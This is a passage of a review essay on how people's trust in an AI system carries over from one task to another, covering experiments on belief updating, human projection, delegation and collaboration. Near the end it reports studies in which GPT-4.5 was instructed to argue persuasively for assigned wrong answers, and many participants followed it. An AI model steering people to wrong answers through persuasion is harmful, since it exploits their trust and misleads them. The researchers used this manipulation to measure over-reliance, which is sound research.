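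Pairs of questions that don't change people's beliefs reveal little about how people generalise, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and showed respondents more of those. In the final test, BERT distinguished a pair that changed beliefs from one that did not 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was correct was right 60% of the time, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69%. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern that depends on more than the subject of the questions.

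Vafa and colleagues then applied BERT to 10,000 random pairs. On average, it predicted a 0.46 chance that a person would change her belief after a wrong answer and a 0.32 chance after a right one. Both figures may be too high, because belief changes were unusually common in the data BERT learned from. Still, the difference between them is consistent with what the experiments on gauges and drones suggest about distrust.

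As with human advisers, it can be reasonable to react more to failures than to successes. Someone with consistent beliefs who expects the model to get the first question right 80% of the time should revise her beliefs four times as much after a wrong answer as after a right one. If people don't report small changes, they will also report a change more often after wrong answers.

### Choosing where to use a model

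Beliefs like these matter because people decide what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues measure a model's performance in use as

performance = Σ h(x) × t(x)

where h(x) is the share of a user's requests that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it does not. An ordinary benchmark fixes h(x) in advance. In practice, it depends on what the user thinks the model can do, so a better model can do worse on the questions she gives it.

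Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user sees the first model's limits and uses it only for arithmetic, so all its answers are right. She sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and concludes that it can do all three. If she gives it ten questions of each kind, ten of its 30 answers will be wrong. The second model is at least as good on every question, but the user's mistaken inference makes it less reliable in use. Gans makes a related economic point that an uneven AI is worth more to people who can find out where it is reliable.

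To compare real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs would match each model's answers. For a question on which a person believes the model has a chance b of being right, the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The number α sets how much mistakes matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when she thinks its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers averaged the score over pairs of questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. They tested eight models, three of which appear here.

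| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 came first at the 50% threshold and last at 99%, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, went from last to first. This can happen because, when α is 99, the formula's score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 is right more often, so people who try it are more likely to see a right answer, which can make them trust it more on the questions it gets wrong too. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

 

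The ranking is weak evidence. GPT-4 was still first at the 90% threshold, and at 99% the best and worst of the eight models differed by only 0.013. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs and have no margins of error. If a model got 100 of those questions wrong, and beliefs about them had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance would typically shift its score by about 0.02.

The beliefs in this comparison were also simulated, so nobody tried GPT-4 or Alpaca and then decided what to use it for. BERT predicted whether a person would change her mind, and the researchers used survey averages for the size of the change. The formula then uses the belief rather than a decision about whether to use the model, so a belief of 62% counts as partial trust even for a user who would insist on 99% before relying on it.

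The rescaling also matters, because at high thresholds it barely raises a model's score for making fewer mistakes. Suppose an older model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and a newer one gets 20 wrong, and people think each of the older model's answers has a 61% chance of being right and each of the newer model's a 62% chance. If people follow answers in proportion to these beliefs, they will follow about 37 wrong answers from the older model and 12 from the newer, yet the newer model scores slightly lower at the 99% threshold. All eight models are also several generations old now, so the results are weak evidence of which current model would mislead people most.

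Some of the survey responses are better evidence of misplaced confidence. In one example, respondents who saw a model correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, which Llama-2 (70B) got wrong. In another, a correct answer about Hume's moral philosophy made respondents more confident that the model could tell which of two acts was clearly wrong, which it also failed to do. In both cases, success in a strong area raised trust in a weak one, but the researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are.

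In a smaller experiment with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues compared how well people generalise about language models and about other people. Respondents knew that some answers came from humans and some from AI, but not which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a human had given it. This is consistent with people applying to AI the rules they learned from dealing with each other.

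### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose one such rule. They call it human projection: people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. In their model, the difficulty a person thinks a task has for AI is

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

where λ runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for complete projection. The person also thinks of an AI as having a single level of ability within a field. Success on a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, since a weak performer would probably have failed, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability.

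They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, and its accuracy was essentially unrelated to how hard people found them.

In the first experiment, 911 people solved ten problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved them. Another 222 made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point rise in how difficult a problem was for humans, expectations fell by about 7 points for a person and 3 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Expectations may have fallen less for ChatGPT partly because people believe machines are good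 at mathematics. Among participants who judged humans, the estimates of the most optimistic tenth fell with difficulty at nearly the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT.

Participants then estimated the chance of success on one problem, saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different easy or hard problem, and estimated again. After ChatGPT succeeded, expectations rose more if the solved problem was hard. The results imply a difference of about 13 points between the easiest and hardest problems shown. After a failure, expectations fell more if the problem was easy, but the difference was only about 5 points.

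Participants always had to predict performance on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem might have raised their expectations partly because the two were similarly hard, as Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge. The experiment also covered only school mathematics, so it doesn't show that solving a hard equation makes people expect better advice on nutrition. The closest sign of projection across subjects is an example from Vafa and colleagues. BERT predicted that people would be more likely to revise their beliefs about how a model would do on a complex chemistry question if it failed a basic question about colour than if it got it right.

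Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist that projection is a bias. A typical user knows little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, so human difficulty may be her best guide to which tasks are hard for it. It would be a good guide if the same tasks were hard for humans and AI. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that they are not, because AI models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own thinking. It concludes that people's intuitions about how AI generalises are far off, but it does not measure those intuitions.

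### Using AI for the easy problems too

If people think of ability as a single quantity, they should find it hard to use an AI for only some tasks. Someone who sees it beat humans at hard problems will conclude that it is more able than humans and expect it to win at easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under complete projection, using the AI for one kind of task and humans for the other is never a stable outcome, even when that division would work best, so a person ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing.

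They tested a version of this in a second experiment, in which participants chose between a human and an AI to solve two kinds of problem. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 practice choices, seeing after each one whether their pick had succeeded, and then chose who would solve ten new problems of each kind.

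| Final choice | Expected number right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Humans for both | 10.1 |
| AI for both | 13.2 |
| AI for high-school problems, humans for grade-school problems | 14.4 |

For 59 participants, the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like presentation. Of these, 34% used it for both kinds of problem, and 55% made the best choice. The other 58 read about a "black box" with no human features. Of these, 15% used it for both kinds, and 73% made the best choice. A human-like presentation therefore seems to encourage people to use an AI where it is weaker. It also raised expectations of the AI generally, but the effect on using the AI for both kinds remained after the researchers adjusted for those expectations.

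This experiment is closer than most to the programmer's situation, because the AI had a real advantage on one kind of problem and a real disadvantage on the other. Most participants avoided the mistake, and its effect was fairly small, a loss of about one right answer in 20. Those who made it had many chances to learn, but they saw results only for the option they picked each time, so some may have known little about how the AI did on easy problems. An earlier sample of 309 people also used the black box for both kinds less often than Morgan, but did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems by school level in the second sample.

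### Wrong answers about parenting

Projection can also make people reject an AI that is mostly good. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey matches each question to answers that people have checked. Its advice is sound, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one the user asked.

Some of these misunderstandings seem more reasonable than others. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on baby food brands. Neither answer helps her choose a seat, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which parents rated the two answers equally useless but rated one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other.

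They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were more reasonable mistakes for 451 parents and less reasonable ones for 454. Parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust in it by 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. The difference in use is statistically significant (p = 0.045), but only about 21 people used the chatbot in total.

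The experiment studied how mistakes reduce trust, and it varied how strange the mistakes looked, not how hard the questions were. It still suggests a problem for people who rely on an AI in a field where it is weak. A parent can see that advice on baby food doesn't answer a question about car seats, so she is unlikely to act on it. The programmer could much more easily act on a carbohydrate estimate that is 20 g too high, because it looks reasonable. If strange mistakes reduce trust the most, people may place too much trust in an AI whose mistakes all look sensible.

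### What should people expect of an AI that proves theorems?

Human projection makes a prediction about AI that succeeds at extremely hard mathematics. A common model for scoring school tests, which fits the assumptions of Dreyfuss and Raux, gives the chance of success as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be ordinary, with an ability of 0, or strong, with an ability of 2. She gives an easy sum a difficulty of −2 and a hard theorem a difficulty of 4. She thinks a question about carbohydrates is fairly easy, at −1. If she sees one result and updates by Bayes' rule, she should reach these beliefs:

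| What she sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Expected accuracy on carbohydrates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 84% |
| It gets the easy sum right | 53% | 85% |
| It proves the hard theorem | 87% | 92% |
| It gets the easy sum wrong | 13% | 76% |
| It fails to prove the theorem | 47% | 84% |

The AI's success on the theorem raises her expectations of its answer about carbohydrates by 8 points, while its success on the sum raises them by less than 1. If skill at theorems is unrelated to skill at nutrition, the whole rise is a mistake. A person who reasons this way would be most likely to misjudge an AI that is excellent at hard problems and mediocre at questions that look easy.

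This is a prediction, because neither Vafa and colleagues nor Dreyfuss and Raux showed people a proof of a hard theorem and then asked what they expected in another field. Dreyfuss and Raux state their assumptions for school problems, and say the relevant inequalities would reverse for tasks so hard that even very able performers fail. The formula above gives the same pattern at every difficulty, but people may not reason about theorems that way.

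The effect is likely to be smaller for two further reasons. First, the calculation assumes that the same ability underlies mathematics and nutrition, but for most random pairs of questions in the survey by Vafa and colleagues, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see some abilities, such as mathematics and physics, as more closely related than others, such as mathematics and literature. A proof might raise expectations a lot for physics but hardly at all for cooking. Second, people also see AI fail at simple tasks, such as counting the letters in a word. With the numbers in the table, one failure on the easy sum exactly cancels the effect of one proof of the theorem.

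### A newer experiment

An experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on how far projection affects behaviour. In it, 577 Americans saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then looked at new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. The rules gave them an incentive to bid what the chance was worth to them.

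Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But errors on easy diagrams lowered bids only slightly more than errors on hard ones, to an average of 23 cents rather than 25 (p = 0.16). The researchers had expected a clear difference and planned the study to detect one of about 5 cents, so a smaller effect remains possible.

Errors on easy diagrams did have a larger effect on what participants said about AI in general, such as whether it makes them more productive (p = 0.036). So projection may influence people's opinions without changing what they will pay. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also showed a sign of projection in their bids. After five errors, they bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams. This comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

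Someone who doesn't mind risk and bids 27 cents for a 50-cent reward thinks she has a 54% chance of winning it, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The group that bid 27 cents had watched the tool succeed 90% of the time, and the group that bid 21 cents had watched it succeed 50% of the time, so a 40-point difference in its record moved the implied chance by only 12 points. Participants may have bid less because they disliked the risk, or because they had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams and doubted their skill. Still, people may update too little even within one kind of task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also found too little updating in an experiment with several tasks.

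Unlike the earlier studies, this one varied only the tool's errors, and every diagram belonged to the same field. Anthis and colleagues suggest future work on the transfer of error patterns between fields such as diagrams, writing, mathematics and coding.

### What people say AI can do

Surveys show that the public distinguishes between AI's abilities. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in the spring how much they trusted AI to do four things. Of these adults, 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 38% to create original ideas, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. So at least 24% trusted AI to provide accurate information but not to make ethical decisions. In another YouGov poll, 44% expected that in ten years AI would be better than professionals at creating software, and 32% expected it to be better at diagnosing medical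 conditions.

Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. According to oracore.dev's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy*, 75% judged AI at least as good as humans at research, and 44% said the same of service and support. Many respondents probably took "research" to mean looking things up, so AI models' poor results at choosing between research proposals are weak evidence that the 75% figure is too high.

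People who work closely with AI expect more of it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 91% of staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other adults said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters.

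Staff might be generalizing from their experience of AI in its strongest fields to everything else, which would be carryover on a large scale. But they also do different jobs from most people, know more about the technology and have chosen to work on it, and their forecasts may be right. These surveys measured people's expectations, but none asked about an AI's ability in one field before and after showing people its record in another, so we can't tell how much of those expectations comes from success elsewhere.

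## Does an AI's record on one task change how far people rely on it in the next?

Vafa and colleagues showed people a single answer from a language model and asked what they now expected on a different question. In a few other experiments, participants worked with an AI on one task, saw how well it did, and then decided whether to rely on it for another. In the most detailed of these, a good record on one task slightly raised people's expectations of the AI on the next, and people handed over more decisions when they expected it to do better. The experiment did not measure whether this led them to accept more wrong answers. In another study, however, people were less willing to work with an AI that had beaten them at something else.

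### One assistant, three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment in which 240 American adults worked with a simulated assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan one-day trips and answer questions about everyday pictures. Each task had ten questions, for a total of 7,200 decisions. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on three grammar questions, six travel questions and nine picture questions. They randomly assigned participants to the six possible task orders, so that each task came first, second and third equally often.

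At the start of each task, participants estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next question right. They also rated their confidence in their own ability. They either answered each question themselves or let the assistant answer for them. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the assistant's chances again. Good performance earned a bonus of up to £3.

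Participants who finished one task with a higher opinion of the assistant also started the next with a higher opinion of it. A 10-point difference in belief at the end of one task went with a difference of about 3 points at the start of the next. In a simpler model that pools all the answers, the latter difference was 4.3 points.

Within each task, participants changed their minds in the right direction but too slowly. As a benchmark, the researchers had asked them what they would believe if the assistant's next answer turned out right, and what they would believe if it turned out wrong. Someone who says her belief would barely move must be treating it as if it already rested on a lot of evidence. If her starting belief is worth n earlier answers, Bayes' rule says that the result of question t should move it by

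change = (result − belief before the question) / (n + t)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose she starts at 70% and treats this as worth ten earlier answers. One wrong answer should then lower her belief by 70/11, or 6.4 points. If the assistant gets only three of the ten questions right, she should finish at 50%. Participants moved about half as far as this rule implies (a ratio of 0.52), so she would finish at about 60%.

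Some of that shortfall may be measurement error, because any noise left in the benchmark after quality checks makes people look less responsive than they are. Only 3,430 of the belief changes passed the strictest checks, which removed, for example, people who said a wrong answer would raise their opinion of the assistant. Looser checks gave similar ratios, from 0.47 to 0.49. If people do learn this slowly, a mistaken expectation they bring from one task will last well into the next, even when they see the correct answers.

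### Carryover or general optimism?

The link between beliefs on successive tasks doesn't prove that one caused the other, because some people expect a lot of AI whatever the task. They would finish the first task and start the second with high beliefs even if nothing carried over between them. In the experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation went with starting beliefs that were 8.4 points higher. The researchers checked whether AI literacy or an enjoyment of hard thinking could explain the link between tasks, and neither did. They did not test general trust in automation, the trait most likely to explain it.

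The paper's appendix contains several other models, which help to separate the two explanations.

| What predicts the next starting belief | Change per 10 points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final belief on the last task, all answers pooled | 4.3 | 3.4 to 5.2 |
| Final belief, partly allowing for each person's usual level | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Final belief, comparing each person only with herself | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 |
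| The assistant's actual accuracy on the last task | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Actual accuracy, among people with the same final belief | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

The estimate shrinks as the models allow more fully for differences between people, and it nearly vanishes when each person is compared only with herself. That last comparison tends to hide real carryover, so it supports optimism less strongly than it appears to. Suppose someone starts the second task with unusually high expectations. Because she learns slowly, she also finishes it with a high belief. By the third task, her starting belief has returned to its usual level. Her final belief rose between the first and second tasks, while her starting belief fell between the second and third, and this pattern pulls the estimate towards zero or below. With only two usable starting beliefs per person, the distortion could be large.

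The assistant's actual accuracy is a better test because the task order was random. Participants who had just seen the assistant do well were otherwise much like those who had just seen it do badly, so optimism can't explain a difference between them. An increase in accuracy on the previous task from 30% to 90% raised participants' starting belief on the next task by about 5 points, with an interval from roughly 3 to 8.

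This estimate has two weaknesses. First, the assistant was always poor at grammar and always good at pictures, so the effect of its record can't be separated from the effects of the tasks themselves. For instance, people may find it more alarming when an AI fails at grammar than when it fails at planning a trip. The researchers fixed the accuracies to follow the same people through strong and weak tasks, but they could have done this while varying which task was the strong one.

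The other weakness is that the estimate combines two different comparisons. On the second task, participants have seen one earlier record. By the third task, they have all seen both of the other tasks, and only the order differs. If people average everything they have seen, the third task should show no effect, and the combined estimate will be about half the effect of a single earlier record. In that case, the true effect of an earlier record rising from 30% to 90% could be around 10 points instead of 5.

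When the researchers put final belief and actual accuracy into the same model, accuracy no longer mattered. They conclude that people's impressions shape their next expectations and that the assistant's true accuracy has no separate influence. A good record could still raise expectations by improving those impressions, in which case it should make no further difference among people whose impressions are already the same.

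The same result is evidence that optimism isn't the whole explanation. Suppose two people both finish a task thinking the assistant is right 60% of the time, but one saw it get three questions out of ten right and the other saw it get nine. The first person is probably more optimistic, since she reached the same belief on much worse evidence. If optimism were all that linked the tasks, she should also start the next one with higher expectations. In the data, people like her started very slightly lower, if there was any difference. So the record itself probably accounts for a fair part of the link, though the experiment can't show exactly how much.

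### Was it a mistake?

The researchers assume that a rational person would ignore the last task entirely, so they count any influence from it as an error. That standard is too strict for an assistant whose abilities may be related. Under the earlier illustrative figures for rational carryover, which include a correlation of 0.5 between the two abilities, a record that is 60 points better over ten answers would justify expecting about 10 points more in the next field. Participants raised their expectations by 5 points, or perhaps 10, so they may have carried over about the right amount or too little.

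Participants began all three tasks with almost the same expectations of the assistant, once the researchers allowed for their previous belief and some personal traits. They expected it to do slightly worse on pictures than on grammar, by 2.5 points, although it was 60 points better on pictures. The model also implies that the average starting belief about grammar was well above the true 30%. People who moved from pictures to grammar therefore expected too much mainly because they didn't know this assistant was bad at grammar, and only slightly because of what they had just seen it do with pictures.

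Participants had little way of knowing this, since the assistant was a simulation and people may reasonably expect an AI to be good at grammar. But the same can happen with a real system. The programmer may expect too much of her assistant's carbohydrate estimates because she knows nothing about how well AI handles nutrition. She might have expected nearly as much if she had never asked it to write code.

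### From belief to delegation

Participants who believed more strongly in the assistant were more likely to let it answer. When someone's belief in it was 10 points higher, the odds that she delegated were about 20% higher, so a person who would otherwise delegate half the time would do so about 55% of the time. Among people with the same belief about the assistant, those who were surer of their own ability delegated less.

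Participants' choices to delegate also differed between tasks in a way that their starting beliefs did not. At the same level of belief, the odds of delegating were about twice as high for travel as for grammar, and about three times as high for pictures as for grammar. Participants may have felt better able to judge a sentence than to plan a trip or identify something in a picture. Being less likely to delegate grammar gave them some protection, because the assistant was worst at it.

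The paper does not estimate how many wrong answers participants accepted because of carryover, but its figures allow a rough guess. If a record that is 60 points better raises belief by 5 points, and belief affects delegation as the model suggests, a person who delegates half the time would hand over about one extra question in 40. If she could get 70% of the grammar questions right alone and the assistant gets 30%, she would end up with about one fewer right answer in every 100 questions. This assumes that raising someone's belief changes her behaviour as much as an equal difference in belief between people predicts, which the experiment didn't test. The loss might also be larger for people who never see the correct answers.

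The researchers could compare how often participants let the assistant answer the first grammar question when they came straight from pictures and when they came straight from travel. But only about 40 people did grammar second in each of these orders. With groups that small, the experiment would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 30 percentage points on that question, so it could easily miss an effect of the size that the beliefs suggest.

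### When the AI fails on one kind of question

Other experiments have measured behaviour more directly, but mostly after failures. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had participants bet on a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the result. The researchers invented the questions and left out key information, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and had to go by the stated confidence.

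Normally, the system was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. One version of the experiment mixed trivia and mathematics questions, and the system made a run of confident errors on only one of the two types. Afterwards, bets on that type fell by 0.94 cents. Bets on the other type fell by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, although there had been no such run of errors on it. Thirty-one people saw the errors on trivia, and 31 saw them on mathematics.

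Participants could bet that an answer was right or that it was wrong, so a smaller bet does not necessarily mean that they trusted the answer less. Someone who was sure an answer was wrong would bet a lot. Lower bets show that participants had become less sure when to accept an answer and when to reject it. They therefore mainly carried distrust of the stated confidence from one type of question to the other.

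Some of this distrust was sensible. If a system is 90% confident in a series of wrong answers about mathematics, its confidence about trivia may be unreliable too, since the same system produces both figures. But the distrust also reduced participants' earnings. In the main experiment, which did not separate the types of question, participants who had seen five confident errors later earned about 4 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for those who had seen none, even though the system had gone back to normal.

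An AI's errors in one task can lower or raise people's reliance on it in another, depending on which task they are good at. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had participants delegate predictions in two unrelated tasks, one of which matched their own expertise. Some worked with an AI that was better than they were even in their own field. When it made systematic errors in the other field, they relied on it less in their own, where they should have kept using it. For others, the AI was better in the field they didn't know. When it made systematic errors in their own field, they correctly relied on it more in the other one.

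Perhaps the second group saw a division of labour. Someone who sees an AI fail at a task she does well may conclude that it is meant for the other task. If so, people may consider what an AI is for as well as its overall record, and its weakness at one task can make its strength at another easier to see.

### When the AI does well first

Evidence that success leads to more use is harder to find, but a writing study provides some. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) asked bilingual participants to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, with help from a language model. They varied which language came first. Language models are usually somewhat weaker in Spanish, and writers who began with the Spanish assistant later used the English one less. There was also moderate evidence that writers who began in English used the Spanish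 assistant more.

One group used the assistant less the second time, and the other used it more. This pattern fits carryover better than practice or tiredness, either of which would probably have pushed both groups in the same direction. However, the evidence for the increase is weaker than for the decrease.

The extra use did no measurable harm. In a second experiment, readers saw an advertisement and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. The order in which writers had used the assistants did not affect how persuasive their advertisements were.

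A model's performance in English is relevant to its performance in Spanish, but Biswas and colleagues treat any influence of one language on the other as a violation of choice independence, the principle that a choice should not depend on things irrelevant to it. They cite a general knowledge test on which GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English and 84% in Spanish, so good results in one language were decent evidence about the other. They also cite tests on which models did much worse in Spanish. A writer who knew neither set of results could reasonably have used her experience with the model in English as a guide to its Spanish.

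People may rely on this inference most when they can't judge the second task themselves. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which people classified familiar and unfamiliar material with an AI's help. Their trust in the AI on unfamiliar material depended partly on how well it did with material they knew. The programmer is in a similar position when she asks about carbohydrates.

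People don't give an AI the same freedom in every task. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages, for five everyday jobs. The students trusted it least to email a professor, at 3.1 out of 5, and most wanted to approve its actions on that task, at 4.65. Checking which version of an assignment to hand in had higher stakes but worried them less, perhaps because they could verify the result before acting on it.

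These students were responding to what could go wrong, and the researchers did not vary the agent's performance on earlier tasks. A person might trust an agent more after every success and still insist on reading an email before it goes out. Caution about consequences could therefore limit the harm from trust carrying over between tasks, but mainly where people can see that an action is irreversible. The programmer has no such warning before acting on a wrong carbohydrate figure, because it looks like ordinary information.

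### An AI that beats you at poker

Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025), in *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People’s Willingness to Collaborate*, found that an AI's success in one field can make people less willing to work with it in another. They asked 797 people to imagine that they had just played in a poker tournament. Each participant read about a human or AI counterpart who had done as well as the participant or better, then rated how likely they would be to work with that counterpart on an unrelated task.

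Participants preferred the AI to the human whether or not the AI had played better than they had. But they were less willing to work with an AI that had beaten them than with one that had done equally well. Asbach's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Do I want to work with this AI?*, which includes the same study, links this reluctance to lower trust in the AI's good intentions and integrity. More surprisingly, participants also had less trust in the competence of the AI that had played better.

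The researchers explain this by social comparison, people's habit of measuring themselves against others. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy, one of the researchers, writes in the HIIG blog post *Emotionless competition at work* (2025) that people who lose to an AI may feel envy or self-doubt and distance themselves from it, as they might from a human rival. In his account, they think less of its competence because this protects their self-esteem.

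Another possible explanation is that the task was poker. Good poker players hide what they know and mislead their opponents, so a person might reasonably wonder whether an AI that excels at poker is honest. This would explain the lower trust in its integrity and intentions, but it would not as easily explain the lower trust in its competence.

Participants may also have taken the winning AI for a specialist. People who hear that a program is outstanding at poker may assume it was built for poker and expect little of it elsewhere. An AI that plays about as well as they do could seem more like a general assistant. This explanation accounts for the lower trust in competence without assuming envy. It would apply less to the programmer, who already knows that her assistant answers questions on many subjects.

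The results may not conflict with the three-task experiment. Asbach and colleagues compared an AI that was better than the participant with one that was equally good. They left out a worse AI because no company would advertise poor results. In the three-task experiment, the assistant's record ranged from 30% to 90%. People could become more willing to work with an AI as it improves from bad to adequate, and then less willing once it starts to outperform them.

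The two studies also measured different things. The poker study was about working with a colleague, which is partly a social matter, and participants had nothing to gain from choosing a capable one. In the three-task experiment, they could earn a bonus by letting the assistant answer when it was likely to be right. Asbach suggests that payment for good results could reverse the effect. He also thinks the effect might weaken or reverse if the AI won by a huge margin, such as by coming first in a 500-player tournament in which the participant came last.

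### An experiment that could settle it

The existing studies do not establish why an AI's success on one task sometimes makes people more willing to use it on another and sometimes less willing, or whether any increase in reliance makes their decisions worse. A single experiment in two stages could address both questions.

In the first stage, participants would see an AI answer questions about either poker or arithmetic, along with the correct answers. Within each field, the questions would be the same, but participants would be randomly assigned an AI that was right 50%, 75% or 95% of the time. This would separate the effect of the AI's record from the effect of the task, which the three-task experiment could not do. Some participants would also answer the questions and see their own score beside the AI's, while others would only watch. Another group would skip this stage, to show how much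 people rely on the AI when they have seen no record.

In the second stage, everyone would estimate the carbohydrates in photographed meals, receive the same advice and give a final estimate. The researchers would pay only some of them for accuracy. They would measure the weight of advice and ask participants what they expected of the AI and how willing they were to keep working with it. Nobody would see the correct answers at this stage, since the answers would reveal how good the AI's nutrition advice was and make the effect of its earlier record harder to isolate.

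The explanations for the poker result make different predictions.

| Explanation | When a stronger record should make people less willing |
|---|---|
| People dislike being beaten | When they see their own lower score beside the AI's, and less so when they are paid for accuracy |
| Skill at poker suggests dishonesty | After poker but not after arithmetic, even for people who only watched |
| The AI looks like a specialist | Even for people who only watched, along with lower expectations of its accuracy |

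If none of these applies, a stronger record should raise both expectations and the weight of advice in every group. The measures could also give conflicting results. Someone might dislike an AI that has beaten her, and say so, but still move further towards its estimates when money depends on them.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If the average weight each person gives advice has a standard deviation of 0.25 across people, a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 would require about 400 people at each level of accuracy. Testing whether a visible score changes that difference by 0.05 would require about four times as many people in total.

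To find out whether people rely on the AI too much, the researchers would also need the true carbohydrate content of every meal. They could then calculate the best weight for the advice and see how far each group was from it. In the earlier example of a weak field, the best weight is 0.2, which gives a mean squared error of 80. Suppose people who have seen no record give the advice a weight of 0.30, and those who have seen a strong one give it 0.35. Their mean squared errors would be 85 and about 91. The second group would then have about 11 points of avoidable error, including about 6 caused by the strong record and 5 that would have occurred without it.

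## When do people keep following advice that has become worse?

Trust carried over from one field to another does lasting harm only if people fail to notice that the advice has become worse. People can learn only from the errors they see. Suppose the programmer's assistant is right 95% of the time about code and 60% of the time about nutrition. She catches every coding mistake, because the program fails, but only one in ten nutrition mistakes. She will then see errors in 5% of its code and 4% of its nutrition answers, so its nutrition advice will look slightly more reliable than its code.

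She might still become suspicious if the assistant contradicted itself or said something she knew to be false. In some experiments with human advisers, people learned a little about an adviser's accuracy this way without seeing the correct answers. An AI's mistakes seem harder to notice when it can argue for its answers.

### Advisers that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, reports four experiments on this question. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text chat and could change their answer after each conversation. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for whichever answer the researchers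 assigned.

In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

| Participants | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, had seen correct answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
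| Unsure of their answer, had not seen them | 90% | 88% | 89% |
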